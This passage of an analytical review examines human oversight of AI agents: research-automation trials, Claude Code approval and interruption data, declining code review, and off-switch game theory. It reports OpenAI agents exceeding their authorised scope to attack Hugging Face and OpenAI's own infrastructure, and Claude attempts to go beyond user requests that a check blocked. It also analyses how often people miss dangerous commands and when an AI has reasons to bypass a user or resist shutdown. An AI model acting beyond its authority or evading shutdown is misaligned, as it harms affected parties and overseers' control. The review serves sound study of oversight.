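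A third PaperClaw draft, also unguided, stalled after a feasibility check and scored 3.0 with no measured results. Ye and colleagues infer that human steering mainly helps the weakest runs, which is plausible because a run that has gone well leaves little to repair. But they don't report a guided attempt to rescue the stalled run, so its score shows only that a paper without results gets a low grade. The AutoResearchClaw figures suggest the opposite, since full automation and CoPilot each had two invalid runs and CoPilot's advantage came entirely from better scores on the valid papers.

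The same Claude judge gave AutoResearchClaw's published example papers an average overall score of 4.3, compared with the 7.27 that its developers report for CoPilot. These may not be the same papers, but such scores can't be compared across evaluations.

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, January 2025), an older system, asked for human feedback after every stage. A researcher supplies the idea, and agents with roles such as PhD student and postdoc review the literature, run the experiments and write the report. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview. Papers written with feedback got higher overall scores than those written without it, but with trade-offs in experimental quality and usefulness. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute these trade-offs to the difficulty of getting the agents to do what the researcher had in mind. The researchers who gave feedback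 also evaluated the finished papers, so they may have been judging their own contribution.

AI reviewers gave the papers Agent Laboratory produced an average of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave them 3.8. A high score from an AI reviewer alone is therefore weak evidence that experts would accept a paper, though newer AI reviewers may be more accurate.

### Checking published research with ChatGPT

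Unlike the AutoResearchClaw and PaperClaw comparisons, the trial in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) included researchers working without AI. At seven events between February and November 2024, the organisers randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, and then each team to one of three ways of working. The human-only teams used no AI. The AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. The AI-led teams had to follow ChatGPT's guidance and were not supposed to read the article, the data or the code themselves. The models available were GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

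Each team received a published social science study with its data and code, and had seven hours to check it. The team had to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors, and propose and run up to two robustness checks, extra analyses that test how much a finding depends on the original method. An error counted as major if it could affect the study's claims.

| Average result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
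|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Access to ChatGPT didn't make the researchers better at any of these tasks. The differences between human-only and AI-assisted teams in reproduction rate, speed and robustness checks were small and could easily be chance. The AI-assisted teams found more minor errors, but that could also be chance. They found about one fewer major error per team, after adjustment for differences such as skill and software (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.74 fewer). The trial therefore found no augmentation, which synergy requires. In single judgements, by contrast, adding an AI tended to help when the person was the stronger partner.

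The finding on major errors calls for some caution. Counts varied widely between teams, and human-only teams using the statistics program Stata found the most. AI-assisted and human-only teams did not clearly differ in the share of known errors they missed. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that teams with AI may have left some of the responsibility to it. But among the AI-assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT less tended to find fewer errors. That comparison is small and not randomized, but it does not support the idea that heavy use was the problem.

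In later focus groups, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, although their teams had been no faster on average. They had mostly used it for small jobs, such as writing routine code and finding files, and made the conceptual decisions themselves. AI-led participants said that the AI invented lines of reasoning and lost context, and they described long debugging loops.

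The AI-led teams are a poor test of full automation. ChatGPT could run some code itself, but people still had to upload files, pass on its instructions and often run code on their own computers, without using what they knew about the subject. Current agents can open files and run code directly. Brodeur and colleagues regard the 37% as a lower bound on what a purpose-built system could do. They also note that reproducing a study costs roughly $365 on average at leading economics journals, so a system that succeeds on only a third of papers could still be useful where nobody would otherwise check them.

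### Expert comments on freelance jobs

In many workplaces, guidance means sending bad work back with comments. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, November 2025) tested this on 322 real jobs from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. The researchers chose simple, clearly defined jobs, including data entry, translation and small programming tasks. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and graded the agent's work against them. A job counted as complete only if the work met every criterion marked critical or important. If the work failed, the agent could try again with the expert's comments.

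| Model | Complete at first attempt | Complete after one round of comments | Retried jobs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Comments seem to have helped the weaker models catch up with the stronger ones on some kinds of work. On 91 engineering and architecture jobs, GPT-5's completion rate rose from 30% to 51%, while Claude's rose from 56% to 60%. Across the full set of jobs, roughly half to two thirds remained incomplete even after comments.

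These gains combine the effect of the comments with the effect of another attempt. If GPT-5 had the same 20% chance of completing any job, independently at each attempt, a second attempt without comments would complete 20% of the failed jobs, about as many as it completed with comments. But some jobs are harder than others, so a retry without comments would probably complete fewer. Measuring what the experts added would require a comparison group of retries without comments. Upwork employees wrote the paper, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that freelancers are useful to AI.

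Yi and colleagues also apply the rule for asking to a whole job. Expert help pays for itself if the job is worth more than the extra cost divided by the increase in success rate. If grading and commenting cost an average of $20 a job, Claude's gain of 11.5 percentage points makes them worthwhile for jobs worth more than about $174. The client also learns from the grading which jobs have failed, a benefit the calculation leaves out. A client who used Claude alone and skipped the grading would receive unacceptable work three times in five without knowing which pieces to reject.

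### Agents alone on open research questions

More recent agents can do much of the technical work that the AI-led teams struggled with in 2024. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results. The papers' original authors graded the output. They knew the questions well but may favour their own approach.

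The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Although two papers are a very small sample, the outcome resembles the automated T10 run, where the code worked but the experiment produced no answer. It also suggests that the 37% reproduction rate from 2024 is out of date, since running someone else's code is mostly engineering.

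If this pattern holds, a person would add more by questioning the direction of the research than by approving code. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* doesn't test that, because its agents worked alone. The original authors would have been well suited to step in at a few stages. Comparing such guided runs with the unguided ones could show how much further the agents got with help and how much of the authors' time it took.

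## What people do with AI systems in use

In most experiments to date, researchers decided when people saw the AI's work and how they could respond to it. At work, people often decide this for themselves, and their habits change with experience. Records of real use show which decisions people keep and how closely they check the rest. These records rarely include a score for the AI alone, so they provide little evidence about synergy. It is also hard to tell whether a result comes from a way of working or from the kind of person who chooses it.

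### Consultants who chose their own way of working

A field experiment with 244 management consultants sorted them into cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute lists it as a December 2025 working paper by Steven Randazzo and colleagues. All the consultants worked with GPT-4 on the same business problem, which required them to recommend a brand and write a memo to the chief executive. Nobody told them how to use the AI. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* that the researchers analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges with the model and found these three patterns. They distinguish the patterns by who chose what to do and who chose how to do it.

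| Type | Share of consultants | Who chose what to do | Who chose how | Skill gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborg | 60% | Person | AI to a large extent | Working with AI |
| Centaur | 14% | Person | Person | Knowledge of the subject |
| Self-automator | 27% | AI | AI | Neither |

Centaurs recommended the correct brand most often. Centaurs and cyborgs wrote more persuasive memos than self-automators. Some cyborgs asked the model to check its own work, then accepted its confidently worded justification of a wrong answer.

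These centaurs used the AI less than people do in a centaur system as defined here, keeping most of the work and giving it selected subtasks, such as explaining an unfamiliar industry or refining their own text. Their accuracy is therefore weak evidence about teams in which the AI does a large share. The result also depends on how often GPT-4 was wrong about this problem. With a stronger model, people who accept its answers would lose less accuracy. The group was also small, at about 34 people (14% of 244), so its accuracy rate has a margin of error of up to 17 percentage points. Candelon and colleagues' article ranks the groups by accuracy but doesn't give the rates.

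A larger problem is that the consultants chose their own type. Suppose those who know the industry well find the right brand 80% of the time however they work, and the others find it 50% of the time. If half of the centaurs know the industry but only a fifth of the self-automators do, the centaurs will score 65% and the self-automators 56%, even though the way of working made no difference. The quality of the model's answers could also have affected how the consultants worked. A consultant who noticed an early mistake by the model might have taken back control, while one who saw only good answers let it continue.

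The differences in skill have the same weakness, because someone who wants to learn about an industry will probably ask more questions about it. To show cause, researchers would have to assign ways of working at random. In an article on the study, MIT Sloan suggests making people answer default questions before they start a conversation with an AI. A firm could give these questions to a random half of its staff and compare the results.

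The shares describe what these consultants did, whatever the cause. More than a quarter of them handed over the whole task, even though they knew someone would evaluate their work. Offering people decision points doesn't ensure they will use them.

### Who decides what in coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. In a typical session, the person gave about four instructions, and the agent took around ten actions after each. This division of decisions is close to a centaur system, though the agent also made nearly a third of the planning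 decisions.

People who knew more about the task got more work out of each instruction. A novice's instruction typically led to five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Anthropic counts a session as a verified success only if there is hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices achieved this in 15% of sessions, and users of intermediate or greater expertise in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

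Knowledge of the subject seems to have mattered more than training as a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can direct the agent well without being able to write the script.

However, the same kind of model rated both the person's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript. The expertise rating depended partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore make the user look like a novice, which would produce some association between expertise and outcome even if expertise had no effect.

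### Approvals, interruptions and questions

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), examined how closely people control Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did so in over 40%.

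Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. The table shows the most common reasons for the agent's questions and for people's interruptions.

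| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
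| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Many of the agent's questions were about choices the user might well care about. But the study doesn't show whether the answers were worth the interruption, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Users seldom interrupted to change what they had asked for. Most of their corrections were about how the agent was doing the work, though they could also have changed the objective in their next instruction.

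The comparison by experience has a selection problem like the one in the consultant study. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users probably differed from other people at the start. In addition, Claude classified the reasons for stopping, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions to check its classifications.

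### Whether fewer approvals mean less oversight

In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users stop approving each action and actively monitor the agent instead. That fits the rise in interruptions. A user who no longer approves each action can't refuse a bad one in advance, so interrupting becomes her main way to correct the agent.

The averages don't show that the same people both interrupt and approve automatically. The users who interrupt might be those who still read every request. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Users supply context or corrections in only about a third of interruptions. If that share holds for experienced users, they interrupt to do this in about 3% of turns. This may be enough if the agent seldom makes mistakes, but the study doesn't measure how many errors users missed.

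The loss of oversight also depends on how effective the approvals were. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most commands are harmless. The announcement also describes a more informative experiment, in which each of 1,053 paid testers received one clearly dangerous command among routine requests. Only 13.6% of them rejected it, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

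People and the automatic check together would hardly have blocked more dangerous commands than the check alone, because people caught only six that it missed. By the formula for the accuracy ceiling, a team that always followed whichever was right would have blocked 89.6%, a gain of 0.6 points.

Anthropic was promoting the automatic check. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the check blocks safe ones. Still, the decline during a session is what one would expect if people begin to approve out of habit. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would miss more than half.

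People scrutinized plans more closely than permission requests. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Users are well placed to judge whether a plan fits what they want, while for a permission request they have to judge the safety of a single command, perhaps for the hundredth time that day. Replacing permission requests with an automatic check would probably reduce oversight only a little, and would direct it better, as long as users still read the plan and the result. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, which reduces oversight if nothing replaces them.

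In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The February figures therefore describe habits that people formed under a different default.

### Twice the output and less human review

In software teams, a colleague usually reviews a proposed change, called a pull request, before it is added to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check at a software company whose chief technology officer wanted to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for work by AI.

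| Share of pull requests that received | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Reviewers dealt with the extra work mostly by approving changes without comment. By these figures, the number of changes with some human review still more than doubled, but the number with none rose roughly ninefold. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

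The decline in review seems to have come mainly from the volume of work, rather than from reviewers giving the AI's work less attention because it came from an AI. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Changes with the AI label were just as likely as the others to get a human review, received slightly more comments, and took about 20% longer to get through review.

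The drop in human review had no visible effect on quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the missing reviews had seldom found anything, or the automated reviews caught the same problems. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and don't capture how hard the code will be to maintain, so some problems may appear later.

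The study also shows that comparing self-selected groups can mislead. Early adopters were producing nearly two standard deviations more than their colleagues even before they used AI, so a simple comparison of users and non-users would have made an existing difference look like an effect of AI. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output with her own earlier output and adjusted for changes across the company. By their preferred estimate, AI use multiplied output by about 1.46, so the doubling wasn't all due to AI. Adoption still wasn't random, and the company had unusually generous budgets for AI tools.

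Data from open-source projects show a similar pattern, though selection may again explain part of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for changes with such traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. For "fleet operators", contributors who run many agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so part of their gap predates agents.

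*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person with an AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members of the project. This is worrying because an outsider is less likely to know what a change might break.

### Longer research tasks at OpenAI

People still often step in when agents take on longer work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports on tasks the company's researchers gave to coding agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks.

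This figure is self-reported, and an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. Fortune (2026) likewise notes that OpenAI used its own metrics to claim that it has an "automated research intern". The figure also doesn't show that the interventions were necessary. Some agents might have succeeded without help, and some researchers may have stepped in because they had changed their minds. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the same tasks without intervention. Somewhat less than half of the successful tasks had no recorded intervention, so the agent worked alone on a task that a person had chosen.

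Researchers at OpenAI also have limited time for each agent. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Someone who did nothing but supervise would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, which is consistent with high-level planning making up a minimal share of the agents' output.

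### Tutors who approved every message

At the other extreme, a trial in five British secondary schools had a human tutor check every message the AI wrote before a pupil saw it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, reports the trial, which involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When a pupil answered a maths question wrongly, she got either a written hint or an online chat with a tutor. The platform randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor alone or to LearnLM, a language model Google had trained for teaching. The tutor supervising LearnLM could approve, edit or replace each draft.

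Tutors approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged or after changing only one or two characters, such as deleting an emoji. The main test of learning was the first question of the next topic. Pupils who had chatted with the supervised AI answered it correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those who had chatted with a human tutor alone and 56.2% for those who had received hints. The 5.5-point difference between the two kinds of tutoring had a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so the supervised AI was probably better, but the trial doesn't rule out a small disadvantage. Both kinds of tutoring did about equally well at helping pupils correct the original mistake.

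This is some evidence of augmentation. Because no pupils chatted with LearnLM unsupervised, the trial can't show synergy, or whether the tutors' edits improved the AI's teaching, made no difference or made it worse. The largest group of edits, 44.3%, changed the pace, often because the AI kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. Cutting those questions may have kept pupils engaged or removed some of the effort that helps them learn.

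The edits show what the tutors thought they could add. Another 19.5% changed the tone or persona, for instance to make a message more personal. One tutor mentioned greeting a pupil she had already helped twice, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier chats.

The tutors' later review found only five factual errors, but it covered just the drafts they had edited or rewritten, so it would have missed any error they had approved. LearnLM's task was also easy in one respect, because the platform gave it the misconception behind each wrong answer. Such clear information would seldom be available in history or literature.

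Seventeen expert tutors supervised the chats, so the arrangement saved money only if each tutor could handle more pupils at once. Tutors said they could, and an informal test after the trial supported this, but the trial didn't measure it. A tutor with more chats would have less time to read each draft, as happened to the code reviewers.

### Agents that acted outside their authorised scope

All of these checks depend on the agent's work reaching a person. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond what they were authorised to do and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September, OpenAI said that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks while it strengthened its controls.

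These incidents show that an agent can cause serious harm when nobody is asked to approve its actions. A few disclosed cases can't establish how often this happens. An approval request might not have prevented the harm, since the paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

An automatic check can sometimes stop the agent first. Anthropic describes three cases in which Claude, while being used by the company's own staff, tried to go beyond what the user had asked for. In one, it would have shut down other people's running work. The check blocked the action each time, and the agent then either found a safer way to continue or asked the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, because the check can miss things too.

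## When the person's objective is mistaken

A well-meaning person can give an AI a bad objective by stating her aim badly, choosing a measure that doesn't match her aim, or wanting something that would not be good for her. Some of these errors are much easier to catch at decision points than others are, because she would notice some as soon as someone asked but would sincerely defend others.

### Which mistakes a decision point can catch

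Suppose the manager asks for a report on the German market for bicycle lights. She means lights sold to bicycle manufacturers, but the agent assumes she means lights sold to cyclists. She knows what she wants and has only described it badly. She would correct the misunderstanding if the agent asked her at the start which buyers she meant, or showed her a plan listing the shops it intended to survey. She would also notice it in the finished report, but by then most of the work would be wasted.

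A badly chosen measure is harder to notice. Suppose she wants the German launch to make money and tells an agent that runs the online shop to maximise orders. If it asks whether she wants as many orders as possible, she will say yes, and a plan for raising orders will look right to her. The mistake shows only when orders rise and profit doesn't. She can catch it at a decision point if she sees both figures and still has time to change course. The agent could help her catch it sooner by asking why she wants more orders, or by warning her that a step it is considering would raise orders but lower profit.

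If she wants the wrong thing, asking her what she wants doesn't help. Suppose again that the firm cannot fill the orders it already has, and she believes that it needs more customers. She will answer every question about what she wants sincerely, and each answer will repeat the mistake. An agent that can predict her answers will calculate that asking has no value. Information from outside the request would help, such as delivery records that show a six-week backlog. Even then she may disagree, and she may be right if, for example, she knows that a second workshop opens in the spring.

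Asking a person about consequences can catch errors that asking about wishes misses. Neth (2025, *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*) recalls King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved as a result. He may have worded the wish carelessly, or he may have wanted exactly what he asked for. Asking him whether he wanted gold would not have saved him, but asking what should happen to food he touched might have.

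### A more capable agent and a worse result

Suppose the German web shop sells 100 lights a month at a profit of €20 each, and the agent may use any tactic it finds to increase orders. Better photographs would bring in 40 more orders, adding €800 in profit. Free returns would bring in 60 more orders and €1,200 in profit, but returned lights would cost €1,500. A discount site would bring in 200 more orders at a loss of €10 each. A weak agent finds only the photographs, a better one also finds free returns, and the most capable one finds all three.

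| Tactics the agent finds | Orders a month | Profit when told to maximise orders | Profit when told to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| Photographs | 140 | €2,800 | €2,800 |
| Photographs, free returns | 200 | €2,500 | €2,800 |
| All three | 400 | €500 | €2,800 |

The most capable agent quadruples the requested measure and cuts profit by three quarters. The wrong measure costs the firm nothing with the weak agent, €300 a month with the better one and €2,300 with the best. The manager's experience with the weak agent would also mislead her, because orders and profit rose together while the agent could find only the harmless tactic.

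The gap doesn't have to widen, because a more capable agent may also be better at recognizing that a firm rarely wants to sell at a loss, and may ask before doing so. But each new way of raising orders could raise them without raising profit, so if an agent gets better only at pursuing the measure, the choice of measure matters more.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, a case study by Aon Safdar and Mohamed Saadeldin, describes a similar problem with an agent that spent about ten weeks designing an image classifier. The agent kept a change only if it raised accuracy on the current benchmark. On CIFAR-10, a small set of images in ten classes, accuracy rose by 0.68 percentage points when the agent removed two techniques that mix training images together. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy with a larger model rose by 0.77 points when the agent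 restored a mild version of one of them. The best choice for two other settings also reversed. CIFAR-10 was a poor guide to these choices for the larger problem, but the agent carried them over without comment until people told it to tune the training again. Safdar and Saadeldin did not repeat the runs enough to know how much such differences vary by chance, so the smaller reversals may be noise.

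### The off-switch game

A manager who discovers a mistake in her instructions has to be able to stop the agent. An agent that is certain its instructions are correct has a reason to prevent this, since it can't complete the task once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that an agent that is unsure what she wants can have a reason to let her decide whether to switch it off.

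In the game, the AI tries to maximise the person's utility, *U*, which measures how good an action would be for her. She knows *U*, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI moves first. It can take the action without permission, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she allows the action when *U* is at least 0 and otherwise switches the AI off. Waiting is therefore worth the expected value of max(*U*, 0).

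Suppose the agent is considering writing to every bicycle shop in Bavaria in the firm's name. There is a 60% chance that the manager would welcome this (*U* = +10) and a 40% chance that it would ruin her talks with a wholesaler (*U* = −10). The expected value of acting immediately is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the agent waits for her decision, she allows the letters in the first case and stops them in the second, so the expected value of waiting is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

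The result holds for any probabilities. In every case max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0, so its average can't be lower than the average of *U* or lower than 0. In symbols,

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means expected value. Waiting is strictly better whenever the AI thinks that the action could be either good or bad for her. If it is certain that *U* is +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10 and the advantage disappears.

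Even when asking is free, it has little advantage if the AI is nearly certain. Neth repeats an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in which an assistant called Rob may book Alice an expensive hotel. If Rob thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, the expected utility is 10 if he books right away and 18 if he asks first. If the range is −10 to 90, the figures are 40 and 40.5, so Rob should book without asking if asking would lower the utility by more than half a point. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) notes that later work found that the game's main results depend on human feedback being free.

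### When the person makes mistakes

The game assumes so far that the manager always decides correctly. Suppose instead that she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. She then allows the good letter with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

*e* must be below 0.4 for this to beat the 2 from acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car shouldn't offer an off switch.

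People may reject good actions more or less often than they approve bad ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula in which the chance of error can depend on whether the action is good or bad. If the manager rejects good actions with probability *r* and approves bad ones with probability *b*, waiting in the example is worth 6(1 − *r*) − 4*b*. If she approves everything, *r* = 0 and *b* = 1, so waiting is worth 2, the same as acting without her. The paid testers of Claude Code rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the manager rejected the same share of bad letters and approved every good one, waiting would be worth about 2.5, so most of the benefit of asking her would be gone.

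Designers can't solve this by making the AI as uncertain as possible, because an AI with no idea what the manager wants couldn't tell which letter to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that extra uncertainty gives the AI a stronger reason to defer but eventually lowers the value it produces, and that the loss is steeper when the AI has more actions to choose from.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers whether an AI should ever disobey an order that looks like a mistake. In the paper's model, a person gives a series of orders, and the AI learns from them what she values. If she sometimes errs and the AI's understanding of her is accurate, an AI that acts on its best estimate of her preferences does better on average than one that obeys every order. For instance, a self-driving car should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

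The advantage depends on the AI knowing what kinds of things the manager might care about. If it considers only price and delivery time, for example, it will treat her order to use a slower, more expensive supplier as an error, even if she chose that supplier because she trusts the owner. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, an AI whose model lacked some relevant features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. An AI whose model included irrelevant features erred towards obedience but still did better than one that always obeyed. The researchers conclude that designers should lean towards obedience while models of people remain poor. This protects the manager from the AI's mistakes about what she cares about but leaves more of her own mistakes uncorrected.

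### What the person's utility means

How much the game helps with mistaken objectives depends on what *U* stands for. If *U* is what the manager wants now, she seldom errs, and the agent defers to her even when her aim is bad for her. If *U* is what would serve her interests, her belief that the firm lacks customers leads her to approve harmful steps, so her error rate on these decisions may exceed 0.4. The agent would then do better to act on its own judgement, if that judgement is sound. A manager could reasonably refuse to employ such an agent, since it would also overrule her when it was wrong about her interests.

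*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that she can rank the options. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) drops this assumption and allows her to have several utility functions at once. Suppose she wants the launch to make money but also wants the firm to stay small enough to run herself. A plan that serves one aim and damages the other may be neither better nor worse for her than stopping, so her approval no longer shows that the plan is good.

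The theorem also guarantees nothing about harm to other people. *U* is the person's own utility, so harm to others counts only as far as she cares about it. If a plan is worth +10 to her and −100 to her neighbours, she allows it, and the AI has correctly served her.

### Other objections and the replies to them

The manager may not know everything the agent knows. In the game by Garber and colleagues, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which of the two the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

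| Value of running the code | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. So an AI can have a reason to bypass the user even when it shares her goals and knows that she is rational. Garber and colleagues prove that giving her more information can make the AI defer less.

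Letting the person and the AI talk solves part of the problem. If the AI asked which system she had, they could run the code only when it fitted, which would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues show more generally that the person can safely make the final decision if the AI can tell her everything it has observed. An agent that has read hundreds of pages can't do that in a short message, and the same paper shows that limited communication sometimes makes deferring less attractive. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an AI of this general kind will shut down when it should if several conditions hold, including that the AI knows what the person has observed. That condition would fail if a manager had not mentioned her talks with the wholesaler.

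The person can also learn from which proposals the AI asks about. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes a case in which asking more often lowers the payoff. If the AI asks only about doubtful proposals, the person can infer from a request that the proposal is doubtful. If it asks about all of them, she can't tell which are doubtful and may shut down good ones too.

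Programmers can also make mistakes when they build the AI's model of what people value. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs scenarios in which such a mistake removes the AI's reason to obey a shutdown command. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. If the AI has wrongly ruled out the true explanation of a person's command, it can't learn that explanation from the command. Carey argues for designs that would still shut down even if only one small, verified part of the system worked properly.

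Neth questions whether an AI would value the person's answer even if its model were right. The theorem assumes that the AI maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, so a real system could at best approximate it. An AI designed to give extra weight to the worst case may also prefer not to ask, because the answer could be misleading. An anonymous referee replied that if such designs are dangerous, perhaps nobody should build them. Neth accepts that this is reasonable but considers giving them up a significant drawback, since many people are cautious about risk and might want an AI that is too.

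He also objects that the AI may misread the answer. In the version of the hotel example where Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the room, suppose he mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, with probability *m*. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41*m*, which beats the 40 from booking only if *m* is below about 1.2%. A small chance of misreading is therefore enough to stop a confident AI from asking, though it loses little by asking when that chance is near 1.2%.

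These replies still assume an AI that weighs expected values. Neth points out that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to this. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, the AI's reason to ask comes from the rewards it has learned. That is closer to how developers train agents, but it makes the reason to ask only as reliable as the training. The off-switch game is best taken as an argument for building agents that remain unsure of their objective. Experiments are needed to find out whether existing agents behave as if they were unsure.

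### Whether agents question an unclear or flawed request

Language models often don't ask for clarification even when a request is plainly incomplete. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that models tend to pick one interpretation and answer confidently. When told to ask, the models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes the weakness to training, which mainly rewards models for answering.

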